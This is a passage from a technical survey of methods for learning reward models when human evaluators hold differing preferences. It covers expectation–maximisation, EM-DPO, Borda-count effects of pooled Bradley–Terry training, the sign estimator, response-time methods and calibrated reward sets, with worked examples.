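For ten types, 50 states, g = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is about 170 steps and the algorithm needs about 310, ignoring constants. An earlier condition, which grew as 1/g⁴, would require about 280,000 steps with ten actions. The lower bound applies only when there are at least 1/g types, so it does not contradict the results for two types, which a system can handle in short episodes by using covariances.

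The assumption that types differ in every situation is unrealistic for a chatbot, since everyone may react the same way to a neutral question. Chen and colleagues (2024) relax it to require only that the types become distinguishable over time under every policy. This weaker assumption also fails if the system can keep sending neutral replies, because additional ratings of such replies reveal nothing more about a person's type. They also consider types that become distinguishable under an optimal policy, but learning then requires further assumptions. When the types are very alike, the best policy may be to send only neutral replies, and the system would then never identify the person's type.

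## Finding types in language-model preference data

Most of the methods so far treat each reply as a separate item with its own unknown rewards. But a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of replies, so finding types in its preference data requires reward models that generalise from one reply to another. Many researchers fit one such model per type with expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for data with a hidden label.

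### Expectation–maximisation step by step

EM starts from a guess about the type share and each type's reward function. *Learning Real-Life Approval Elections* (2026), which fits mixtures to real approval votes, describes the two steps that then alternate:

1. In the expectation step, the learner takes the current guess as correct and computes the probability that each evaluator belongs to each type, given that evaluator's answers.
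2. In the maximisation step, the learner refits each type's reward function to everyone's answers, weighting each evaluator by the probability that they belong to that type. The new type share is the average of these probabilities.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each compare a faith-based reply with a secular one for three different prompts. We first guess that the two types are equally common, and that type 1 picks the faith-based reply with probability 0.6 and type 2 with probability 0.4. Bob picks the faith-based reply twice and the secular one once. His answers have probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 under type 1 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 under type 2, so the probability that he is type 1 is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.096) = 0.60.

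| | Faith-based picks | Probability of type 1 | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 of 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Bob | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Cal | 0 of 3 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The learner now refits type 1's rate of faith-based picks as

(0.77 × 3 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.23 × 0) / (3 × (0.77 + 0.60 + 0.23)) = 0.73.

The same calculation gives 0.35 for type 2, and the share of type 1 becomes 0.53. In the Bradley–Terry model, type 1's reward advantage for the faith-based reply grows from 0.4 to 1.0. With these new values, the expectation step gives the probabilities in the last column, and the learner repeats the process until the values settle.

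### Neural reward models and the starting point

The maximisation step only requires training on weighted examples, so it works for a neural network as well as for a table of rates. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO keeps a separate copy of a language model for each type, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of types. The maximisation step trains each copy by direct preference optimisation on everyone's choices, using the weights from the expectation step. The expectation step then uses the reward function that each copy implies. Like the three-option theorem, the method assumes that prompts are independent of a person's type.

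Moment methods offer guarantees about how close the answer is to the truth. EM guarantees only that the fitted model never makes the observed data less likely from one round to the next, provided each maximisation step succeeds. It can stop at a poor solution. If the learner had started with both types at 0.5, Ann, Bob and Cal would each have belonged to type 1 with probability 0.5. Both types would then have received the same new rate, 5/9, and no later round could have separated them. Chidambaram and colleagues list this sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation of their method. They start from groups found by K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

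EM also cannot add information that the data lack. Suppose each evaluator answers one anonymous question, and 70% pick the faith-based reply. If EM starts from two equally large groups that pick this reply with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it estimates that 54% of evaluators pick it with probability 0.78 and the rest with probability 0.61. If the starting probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, it estimates that 66% pick it with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.21. Both estimates reproduce the 70% exactly, so EM stops after a single update, and the difference between them comes entirely from the starting guess.

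### Three invented personalities

The main test of EM-DPO is the simulation described earlier, with three personalities and a single choice per user. The users choose among phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. The first personality likes openness and extraversion and dislikes neuroticism, the second is its exact opposite, and the third likes conscientiousness and agreeableness. Chidambaram and colleagues ran the test with two phrases per choice and again with three.

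The table gives the percentage of choices that the trained models predict correctly:

| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| True type labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| One pooled model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

A third option helps with the two opposed types, as the theory of three-way choices predicts, but accuracy for these types stays about 18 percentage points below that of models trained with true labels. The missing labels are not the only difference, because the models with true labels also had a large amount of training data. A single choice also provides little information about a person's type, so the weights in the expectation step don't clearly favor one type.

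For the third type, three options give slightly lower accuracy than two, and the pooled model does better than both. The pooled model probably does better because the two opposed types cancel out in pooled comparisons, leaving only the third type's preferences to learn. The published accuracies have no error bars, so differences of one or two points may be noise. Three options do improve the reward margin for the third type too (0.73 against 0.59), meaning how much more reward a model gives the chosen phrase than the rejected one.

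The scoring favors EM-DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues fit four models, although there are only three personalities, and score each personality with the model that performs best for it. They also used validation data from the known groups to choose the number of models. A developer looking for hidden types wouldn't have known groups, but could validate with a few people who had each answered many questions.

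### Simulated citizens of four countries

In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues again simulated users, but took their opinions from real polls. They created 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each with answers to 32 questions. For example, a simulated Mexican has an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, because 84% of Mexicans polled supported it. A randomly chosen alternative serves as the rejected answer.

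| Accuracy (%) | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| One pooled model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

EM-DPO is more accurate than the pooled model in two countries and less accurate in the other two. On average, the pooled model is right 73.0% of the time, EM-DPO 73.5%, and the models given true country labels 74.0%. Even knowing each user's country adds only about one percentage point, so any type-finding method had little room to improve on the pooled model.

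EM-DPO's reward margins are larger than those of the models trained with true labels, and Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found further structure within countries. This is unlikely, because the simulation draws each user's answers independently from the national poll, so two Mexicans differ only by chance. A model can also have larger margins because it is more confident, without being more accurate. Real Mexicans who agree on one question probably tend to agree on related ones, but the simulation leaves out these correlations, which a learner would use to identify types within a country.

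### Types that depend on the prompt

In the two-type model, the type share is the same for every prompt. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let it vary, so that a request for a joke and a request for medical advice can draw on different reward functions. A random evaluator prefers reply a to reply b with probability

w1(x) · σ(r1(a) − r1(b)) + w2(x) · σ(r2(a) − r2(b)) + …,

where a small network called the router computes the weights w1(x), w2(x) and so on from the prompt x. The reward functions are simple layers on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues train the whole mixture directly on the pooled comparisons, instead of alternating the two steps of EM. A penalty keeps the weights from becoming too uneven, so that no single reward function takes over.

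In a second stage, the router learns to use a written statement of what the user wants, such as scientific rigour. It needs about 50 examples for each kind of preference. For each example, the method multiplies each reward function's weight by the probability that function assigned to the observed choice, raised to the power 1/τ, then rescales the weights to sum to one. When τ is 1, this is the same calculation as in the expectation step. The router then learns to predict the new weights from the prompt and the statement.

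The "types" in the main experiments represent qualities of a reply rather than groups of people. Shen and colleagues took two datasets that rate replies on several qualities, five in HelpSteer2 and nine in RPR. They turned the ratings on each quality into separate comparisons, removed the training pairs for which all the comparisons agreed, and mixed the rest together. A difference between "type 1" and "type 2" might therefore be one between correctness and brevity.

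On these constructed disputes, the method with routing predicts 78.3% of choices in HelpSteer2 and 82.2% in RPR, compared with 76.3% and 65.9% for a single reward function. In another test, Shen and colleagues trained on about 700,000 ordinary comparisons from many sources, without building in any disagreement. The advantage on RPR was then only about one point, 81.1% against 80.0%. They acknowledge that their tests rely on explicit and partly synthetic statements of what users want.

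### Grouping users while learning their rewards

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses EM to group robot users so that a few policies can serve many people. The number of policies matters because regulators may require separate validation of each one. Users give linked yes/no feedback by labelling short movements as good or bad.

The method, called PREC, first trains a network on everyone's movement data to predict how the robot's state changes, without using any labels. It then freezes this network and uses EM to fit one small reward function per group on top of it. The expectation step assigns each user to the most probable group. A group with only two or three members could then overfit their labels, so the maximisation step also gives every other user a small weight in that group. Kim and colleagues call this "leaky" EM. They prove that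 each round improves a single objective if the group shares stay fixed, but this doesn't guarantee that the groups are correct.

PREC was tested on 30 scripted users in four simulated walking and running tasks, with 50 labels per user. Users differed in how much they valued three features, including stability and energy use. The silhouette score measures how much closer users are to their own group than to the nearest other group, with a maximum of 1. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though that alternative had access to the three true features. The alternatives estimate each user's preferences separately before grouping, so each estimate uses only 50 labels, whereas PREC learns one reward function from the 300 labels of a six-user group.

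The resulting policies also satisfied users better on average than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, including when Kim and colleagues corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. They leave tests with real people to future work.

### Users who fall between types

Two earlier designs represent each person with continuous values instead of a discrete type. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a weighted blend of a few prototypes, so describing a new user takes only a short list of weights. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder to infer a hidden vector from several of a person's answers, and a shared reward model takes that vector as input. The encoder gives a range of likely vectors, so the system can also choose the questions that would narrow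 the range most.

Both designs work well when researchers build the disagreement into the data. In one test, the majority always preferred longer summaries and the minority shorter ones. PAL reached 93% accuracy, compared with 59% for a single model. Poddar and colleagues constructed users who ranked pets differently, or who judged replies by either helpfulness or honesty.

Blends of known types may still fail for someone whose tastes lie outside the range of the training users. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a transformer that infers a new person's rewards from examples in its input. They prove that a simplified single-layer version, which applies a fixed linear formula to an average of the person's choices, can remain wrong even with unlimited yes/no comparisons. They suggest adding response times, which indicate how strong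 a preference is. Enough varied comparisons can reveal one person's rewards, so the failure comes from the network rather than the data.

### Reward Basis Decomposition on real preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, test whether personal differences help predict real people's choices. They use two datasets that record who gave each answer. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on value-laden prompts, and Community Alignment is the five-country dataset described earlier.

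A frozen reward model turns each reply into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Such a list of weights is called a direction. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) builds each user's direction from a few shared directions, usually eight, and splits it into two parts:

user's direction = population direction + personal deviation.

The method fits both parts to the comparisons jointly, using the Bradley–Terry model and penalties on the size of each part. The researchers can then set all personal deviations to zero and measure how much accuracy drops. The eight shared directions are not identifiable, because many different sets produce the same predictions. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the population direction and the users' own directions.

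They first checked that the method can find personal preferences when these exist. In one control, 60 invented personas judged the same 1,200 replies, and for 37% of the distinct pairs that they compared, some personas chose one reply and some the other. In another, they planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, so that half of the users favoured a certain direction and half opposed it, as in the two-type model with exact opposites. The table shows how often each direction predicted the users' choices:

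| Data | One direction for everyone | Each user's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personas | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, opposite preferences planted | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |

RBD therefore recovers planted types from about 15 comparisons per user, but without planted preferences, personal directions do slightly worse than a shared one.

Eldagla and colleagues found a similar result on Community Alignment, using 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model. Setting the personal deviations to zero changed this by −0.07 points, less than the seed-to-seed variation of 0.19 points, so the whole improvement came from the population direction. When the model had only one shared direction, users could differ only in how strongly they favoured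 or opposed it, and only 13 of 1,000 fitted users opposed it.

Eldagla and colleagues looked for several technical explanations. Removing the penalty on personal deviations made no difference, and neither did restricting the analysis to users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, learning a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five comparisons and by 0.5 points with 50. They also split 941 users into two random halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction.

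They also found an error in the published code for LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, that had inflated its accuracy to about 98%. The code formatted the rejected replies differently from the chosen ones, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the right reply from the formatting alone. After the correction, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the original reward model.

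### What the null result can mean

The users in these datasets may agree more than expected. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that PAL with only one prototype could beat the previous best model on Pick-a-Pic, a real dataset of image preferences. They suggest that strict instructions make annotators apply the same criteria instead of their own. This explanation fits Community Alignment less well, because its creators designed the replies to reflect different values. However, the RBD analysis used only the English-language data from that dataset, which probably removed some of the variation between countries.

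Accuracy also misses many differences between types, because it counts only whether a model predicts the right choice. A personal term therefore helps only if it reverses a prediction. Suppose one type prefers reply a to reply b with probability 0.9 and an equally common type does so with probability 0.6. Reply a is the best guess for both, so knowing a person's type adds nothing to accuracy. If the second probability were 0.3, knowing the type would raise accuracy from 60% to 80%. But if such a reversal occurred on only 1% of prompts, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. A test of how well the model predicts probabilities would be more sensitive.

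The planted preferences were also easier to find than real ones are likely to be. The invented personas never made mistakes, and the researchers removed pairs of replies when a persona had almost no preference between them. The personas disagreed mostly along one shared direction, and knowing whether each persona favoured or opposed it was enough to predict 89% of their choices. In PRISM, the weakest planted preference was half the size of a typical difference between two replies. The experiments do not show how much weaker a preference could be before RBD would miss it.

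The controls on PRISM also placed the new preference directly in the reward model's numbers, so they cannot show whether those numbers represent the features on which real people disagree. A reward model trained on pooled choices may barely represent the difference between religious and secular comfort if that difference did not help predict the average choice. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real preferences could be weaker or take another form, and they tested only one underlying reward model.

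Much of the disagreement may also not persist from one answer to the next. If most split votes came from people with no real preference, one of the cases Saravanan and colleagues describe, evaluators would disagree often without falling into types.

Some lasting differences between people may be only in how they use a rating scale, and *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling their feedback mixes these up with differences in reward. Leniency largely cancels out when a person compares two responses, so adding terms for each person to a model could improve its predictions of ratings without improving its predictions of choices.

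Real preferences in other fields do sometimes form groups. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) analyses film preferences from MovieLens, a film-rating site, using models in which each group's rankings vary around a central ranking. A model that infers the number of groups from the data clearly found two, while the result from a standard mixture model was more ambiguous. Both predicted held-out preferences about equally well, giving the correct order an average probability of 0.68. This test compares two ways of grouping users, so it doesn't show how much two groups improve on one.

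## Fitting one reward model without separating the types

Most developers fit one Bradley–Terry reward function to everyone's comparisons without looking for types. On real data such as PRISM and Community Alignment, this predicts people's choices about as well as a model that allows for differences between people. But good predictions do not show how much weight the fitted function gives each group of evaluators. Anonymous comparisons do not in general determine the average reward. The average may not be the right target, but a developer who wants it has to add an assumption or collect another kind of data.

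### Ranking by Borda count

The Borda count of a reply is the probability that a random evaluator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, a pooled Bradley–Terry reward function ranks replies by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation with a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each reply y must match the observed one:

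average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over the alternatives y′ = Borda count of y.

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count gets a higher reward. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the next stage of training then makes the language model more likely to give replies with high Borda counts.

A single reward model can rank two replies wrongly only when the types disagree about them. If every type prefers one reply to another, that reply does better against each alternative and so has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies a result of this kind to users who want different things but share a safety penalty.

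Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types who judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Types A and C each prefer it to the short summary with probability 0.73, and type B with probability 0.05, so a random evaluator prefers it 50.3% of the time. By symmetry, it also beats the long summary 50.3% of the time. The pooled model therefore gives the medium summary a reward 0.013 above the others, although its average reward is 0.33 below theirs.

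The margin is so small that a developer would need about 100,000 comparisons per pair to detect it. It grows when evaluators choose more consistently. For example, doubling all the rewards leaves the order of the averages unchanged, but the medium summary then wins 59% of its comparisons.

### The effect of the alternatives

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives evaluators see. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types judge three replies:

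| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Evaluators prefer y2 to y1 by 50.2% to 49.8%, but y1 does better against y3, winning 57% of the time compared with 52% for y2. Showing y3 more often therefore helps y1. If the dataset contains y1 and y2 equally often, raising the share of y3 from 2% to 4% is enough to move y1 above y2 in the reward model's ranking. The evaluators' preferences have not changed, and more data would not restore the old order. In practice, a language model usually writes the alternatives, so replacing it with a newer version could change the ranking of replies that both versions produce.

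To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used the Pew surveys for which they had estimated separate rewards by party. Starting from equal shares of each alternative, they searched for the smallest change in the mix that would alter the Borda ranking of a question's answers. Such a change existed for 306 of 1,519 questions, and for 136 of them it could change the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the total share between answers was enough. In one example, the question is how likely people are to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranks the third of four answers first, although none of the three groups does, and the average reward is highest for the fourth, "not at all likely".

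The search looks for the most damaging mix of alternatives, so these figures describe the worst case rather than a typical dataset. For the other 80% of questions, no mix of alternatives changes the ranking. Shirali and colleagues also found that the Borda count and the average reward usually agree, perhaps because the parties give similar answers to many questions.

### Why strong preferences count for less

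Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same pooled model in terms of how much influence each evaluator has. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, with a list of weights β for each evaluator, and that the feature differences between paired replies follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The pooled model then learns weights proportional to the average of

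v(β) · β,

where v(β) is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, and p is the probability that the evaluator picks the first reply. The product p(1 − p) is largest for a coin toss and close to zero for a near-certain choice. The more decided an evaluator is, the smaller the multiplier v(β).

The result follows from Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian variables. At the best fit, the average of σ(X·β) · X, where X is the feature difference, is the same for the model as for the evaluators. By Stein's lemma, this average equals β times the average slope of σ, multiplied by a matrix that appears on both sides and cancels. The slope of the logistic function σ is p(1 − p).

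Aouad and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and two features, which we could call warmth and length. Type 1 has weights (2, −1) and type 2 has weights (0, 1), so on average people value warmth and are neutral about length. If the two feature differences are independent with variance 1, the multiplier is 0.14 for type 1 and 0.21 for type 2, because type 1 has stronger preferences. The pooled weights are proportional to

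0.14 × (2, −1) + 0.21 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.28, 0.07).

The pooled model therefore rewards length about a quarter as much as warmth.

An evaluator's influence is the multiplier times β. As β grows, the multiplier approaches zero, but in this setting the size of the influence approaches 0.40. It is 0.21 for weights of length 1 and 0.36 for weights of length 4. Beyond a certain strength, everyone has about the same influence, much as in a vote. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that evaluators with extremely strong preferences are ignored.

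### The sign estimator

In the warmth and length example, for every pair, most evaluators still choose the reply with the higher average reward. This is always true when two Bradley–Terry types are equally common. The pooled model goes wrong because it is fitted to match the win rates, which no single reward function can do. Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which picks the reward function that agrees with the most individual choices and ignores the size of the reward differences.

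The method assumes that preferences are symmetric about their average, meaning that for every group whose rewards differ from the average in one way, an equally large group differs in exactly the opposite way. Two equally common types satisfy this assumption, and so does a bell-shaped population. If two replies have the same average reward, the opposite differences cancel and the vote splits evenly. Raising one reply's reward for everyone makes every evaluator more likely to choose it, so the majority always favours the reply with the higher average reward. A reward function that matches the majority's choice on every pair therefore ranks replies by average reward.

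For rewards that are weighted sums of features, this recovers the direction of the average β but not its magnitude. A developer would know the relative importance of warmth and length, but would have to find by trial and error how heavily to weight the reward against the penalty for changing the model.

Under further conditions, the error in the direction shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four. One condition is that some evaluators lie close to the average in every direction. Two distinct types meet this condition only if half the difference between their weights is no longer than about 0.35 times the average β. In the warmth and length example, half the difference is 1.41 times as long as the average β, so the estimator still converges but without a guaranteed rate.

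Finding the exact optimum is also computationally hard, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the number of agreements. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. They warn against the usual convex substitutes, since using the logistic one produces the pooled model again.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies, a language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to the other. The researchers fitted a list of weights to each simulated person and treated the average of these lists as the truth. With about 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated weights and the true average was 63° for the pooled model and 41° for the sign estimator. The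 pooled model ranked 12% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, these shares rose to 18% and 11%.

The simulated people do not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. It also did better than expectation–maximisation with two, three or five groups, even though expectation–maximisation was given information about which answers came from the same person. But an error of 41° is large, and the test did not use real people's choices.

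The method fails when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. In the earlier example of the offensive reply, the 90% of evaluators who mildly prefer it outvote the 10% who strongly object. Like the pooled model, the sign estimator ranks the majority's choice higher, and more data only makes that result more certain.

### Response times

Response times can reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred option at a speed equal to the reward difference. The person decides when the walk reaches a threshold b on either side. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the rewards scaled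 by a factor that depends on b.

For the offensive reply, anonymous choices cannot distinguish the divided population from one where everyone slightly prefers that reply. With b = ½, the model predicts an average decision time, in arbitrary units, of 0.24 for the 90% with a mild preference and 0.05 for the 10% who object. In the other population, the predicted average is 0.25 for everyone. A cluster of very fast rejections would therefore reveal the minority who strongly object.

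When all evaluators share one reward function, the reward difference is the average endpoint of the walk (+b or −b) divided by the average time. This formula doesn't work for a mixed group, because slow deciders contribute more to the average time. For the offensive reply, it gives +0.27 when the true average is −0.60. Sun and colleagues, who also combine choices with response times, avoid this problem by assuming that their annotators share one reward function.

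Echenique and colleagues instead convert each answer separately into a number. They prove that exactly one smooth function of the response time, multiplied by +1 or −1 for the choice, has an expected value equal to the person's reward difference. Averaging these numbers over all evaluators gives an unbiased estimate of the average reward difference, however preferences are distributed, even with only one answer from each anonymous person. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the learner can recover the average β by ordinary linear regression on these numbers.

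The function depends on the threshold b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest responses. Their timing depends mostly on how far the walk has to go, since the drift has had little time to act. The estimate of b converges slowly, but using it instead of the true threshold increased the error only moderately in simulations.

They also tested the method on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The target was the average of the weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the new method came within about 4° of the target direction and the pooled model within about 6.5°. The gain is small, the problem has only two features, and the pooled model was already accurate.

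A bigger problem is the assumption that everyone has the same threshold. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with half the usual threshold takes about a quarter of the time over a close decision, and the estimator counts the speed as strong preference. If hasty evaluators tend to belong to one type, that type gets too much weight. Chatbot replies also take time to read, and reading a long one could easily take longer than deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. They also note that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, although this would be easy.

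### Two answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues' first repair keeps the usual training method but corrects its prediction of how evaluators will choose. Let D be the difference between two replies' average rewards and V the variance of this difference across evaluators. The pooled model treats a random evaluator as someone with reward difference D, who chooses the first reply with probability σ(D). A Taylor expansion gives a better approximation:

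σ(D) + ½ · σ″(D) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The correction moves the prediction towards one half, because evaluators who disagree produce a closer vote than their average reward difference suggests.

V cannot be estimated from single anonymous answers, but it can be estimated from linked feedback, using the same second-order moment that separates two types. If each evaluator answers the same question twice, the covariance of the two answers equals the variance, across evaluators, of the probability of choosing the first reply. Dividing this covariance by the squared slope of σ at D gives an estimate of V.

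Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then use it to predict the answers to a repeated question, so the developer does not have to ask anyone the same question twice. This works only if the model generalises correctly to repeats, which may be absent from its training data.

The correction is also too weak when preferences are strong. For the medium and short summaries, D is −0.33, so the pooled formula predicts that 41.7% of evaluators choose the medium one, but 50.3% actually do. The true variance V is 3.6, but the estimate from pairs of answers is 1.8 because the logistic function compresses large reward differences. With this estimate, the corrected prediction is 45.3%, which removes about two fifths of the error.

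Shirali and colleagues multiply the correction by a strength α. The theory suggests α = 1, but larger values worked better in their simulation. The simulation had three equally common types, two of which preferred opposite ends of a range. Ordinary training favoured the middle, while the corrected version with α = 1 already favoured the two ends, as the average reward does. In the summary example, α would have to be about 2.4 to close the gap. A developer with real data would not know which α to choose, because the right value depends on how strongly people disagree.

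### Several reward functions that match every split

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) fit a small set of weighted reward functions instead of finding the average. They require the set to reproduce how people split. If 70% of annotators prefer reply a to reply b, then reward functions with a total weight of 70% should rank a above b. They call such a set pairwise calibrated. The method needs several annotators for each pair but no record of who they are.

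A perfectly calibrated set of reward functions can be computationally hard to find, but a small set can be approximately calibrated. Suppose each annotator has a fixed ranking, and we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a fraction p of all annotators prefer one option in a pair, the set's estimate of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 reward functions therefore has a mean squared error of at most 0.01 across pairs, or a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points.

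This argument proves that a small set exists, but a developer can't draw reward functions from real people. Halpern and colleagues (2025) instead train the functions one at a time, fitting each new one to what the existing set gets wrong and then readjusting all the weights. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human annotators. Sets of two to four reward functions often had a lower error on new prompts than any single deterministic reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six functions.

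However, the benchmark is easy to beat. A deterministic reward function predicts a 100 to 0 vote on every pair, so its squared error on a 70 to 30 split is at least 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% directly, and the experiment does not show whether the set does better than such a model.

Halpern and colleagues (2025) do not claim that their reward functions are the true types. If evaluators split evenly into two types with exactly opposite preferences, any reward function paired with its own opposite is perfectly calibrated, so the fitted functions could disagree about length when the evaluators are divided over religion. The method also assumes that each evaluator has a fixed ranking. If evaluators all share the same tastes but often change their answers, the method still produces reward functions that disagree.

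Matching how evaluators split on every pair of replies does not guarantee matching their choices among three or more either. Suppose half of the evaluators rank three replies a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, and b is nobody's favourite. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits evenly, but b is the favourite of a third of the evaluators. Halpern and colleagues (2025) suggest, as one use of a set of reward functions, training a policy on each and picking one at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight. Of two equally well calibrated sets, one could then never show b while the other showed it a third of the time.

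The set could also contain a reward function that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues (2025) prove that removing extreme functions has a limited effect on calibration, but the theorem helps little when disagreement is common. If the majority averages 75% across pairs, which is typical of their datasets, either no function counts as extreme or the theorem allows extreme functions to hold more than half of the total weight.

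### Learning only from unanimous answers

Shirali and colleagues show that direct training can find the policy with the best average reward if the developer knows the types and can get an answer from each type on every pair. However, this training ignores every pair on which the types disagree.

Let there be M equally common Bradley–Terry types. For each type, the odds of preferring reply a to reply b are e raised to that type's reward difference. Multiplying the odds of all the types gives the odds that a unanimous vote favours a:

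P(all prefer a) / P(all prefer b) = e^(M · D),

where D is again the average reward difference. Unanimous votes therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model based on the average reward, with all differences multiplied by M. The developer can train on them with the usual loss after adjusting for M.

In the summary example, all three types prefer the medium summary to the short one in 2.5% of votes, and all three prefer the short one in 6.9%. The short summary wins 73% of the unanimous votes, so training correctly ranks it higher. But the method discards the split votes, which make up more than 90% of the total.

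Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct loss can avoid this when there are more than three types. If a loss depends on the replies only through the trained and reference policies, and finds the best policy with unlimited data, it must ignore split votes. A short calculation shows that the same holds for two types.

Let A and B be the two types' odds of preferring the first reply. The policy is optimal when its reward difference equals the average, D = ½ log(AB), so the expected slope of the loss must be zero there. Write g with two subscripts for the slope after each combination of answers, with 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second. Dividing the expected slope by the probability that both types choose the second reply gives

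g₀₀ + g₁₁ · AB + g₁₀ · A + g₀₁ · B = 0.

If A rises and B falls so that their product stays the same, D stays the same and so do the four slopes, but the last two terms change. The equation can hold for all such A and B only if g₁₀ and g₀₁ are both zero, which means split votes have no effect on training.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-vote loss by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model on chatbot data, with three invented types of evaluator who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The learned reward function agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For direct preference optimisation, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The test didn't measure the effect of discarding data, because the simulation kept drawing new answers for each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators would have had to answer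 the same questions repeatedly.

The theorem applies only to training a policy directly on the answers. A developer who can identify the types can instead train a reward model for each one, average the models, and use the average to relabel the comparisons. Every answer then contributes, even where the types disagree, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type.

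## Turning recovered types into one training signal

Even if a developer knows both reward functions exactly, training still needs a single objective, which those functions don't supply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the logistic choice model becomes an assumption about social choice once evaluators differ. Direct preference optimisation doesn't avoid this, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

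### Three rules that choose three replies

The table gives invented Bradley–Terry rewards, not approval rates, for three replies to "I'm struggling with a loss". A type's regret for a reply is its reward for its favourite reply minus its reward for that reply.

| Reply | Type 1 (60% of evaluators) | Type 2 (40%) | Average reward | Lower reward | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort that draws on faith | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 2 |
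| Secular comfort | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |
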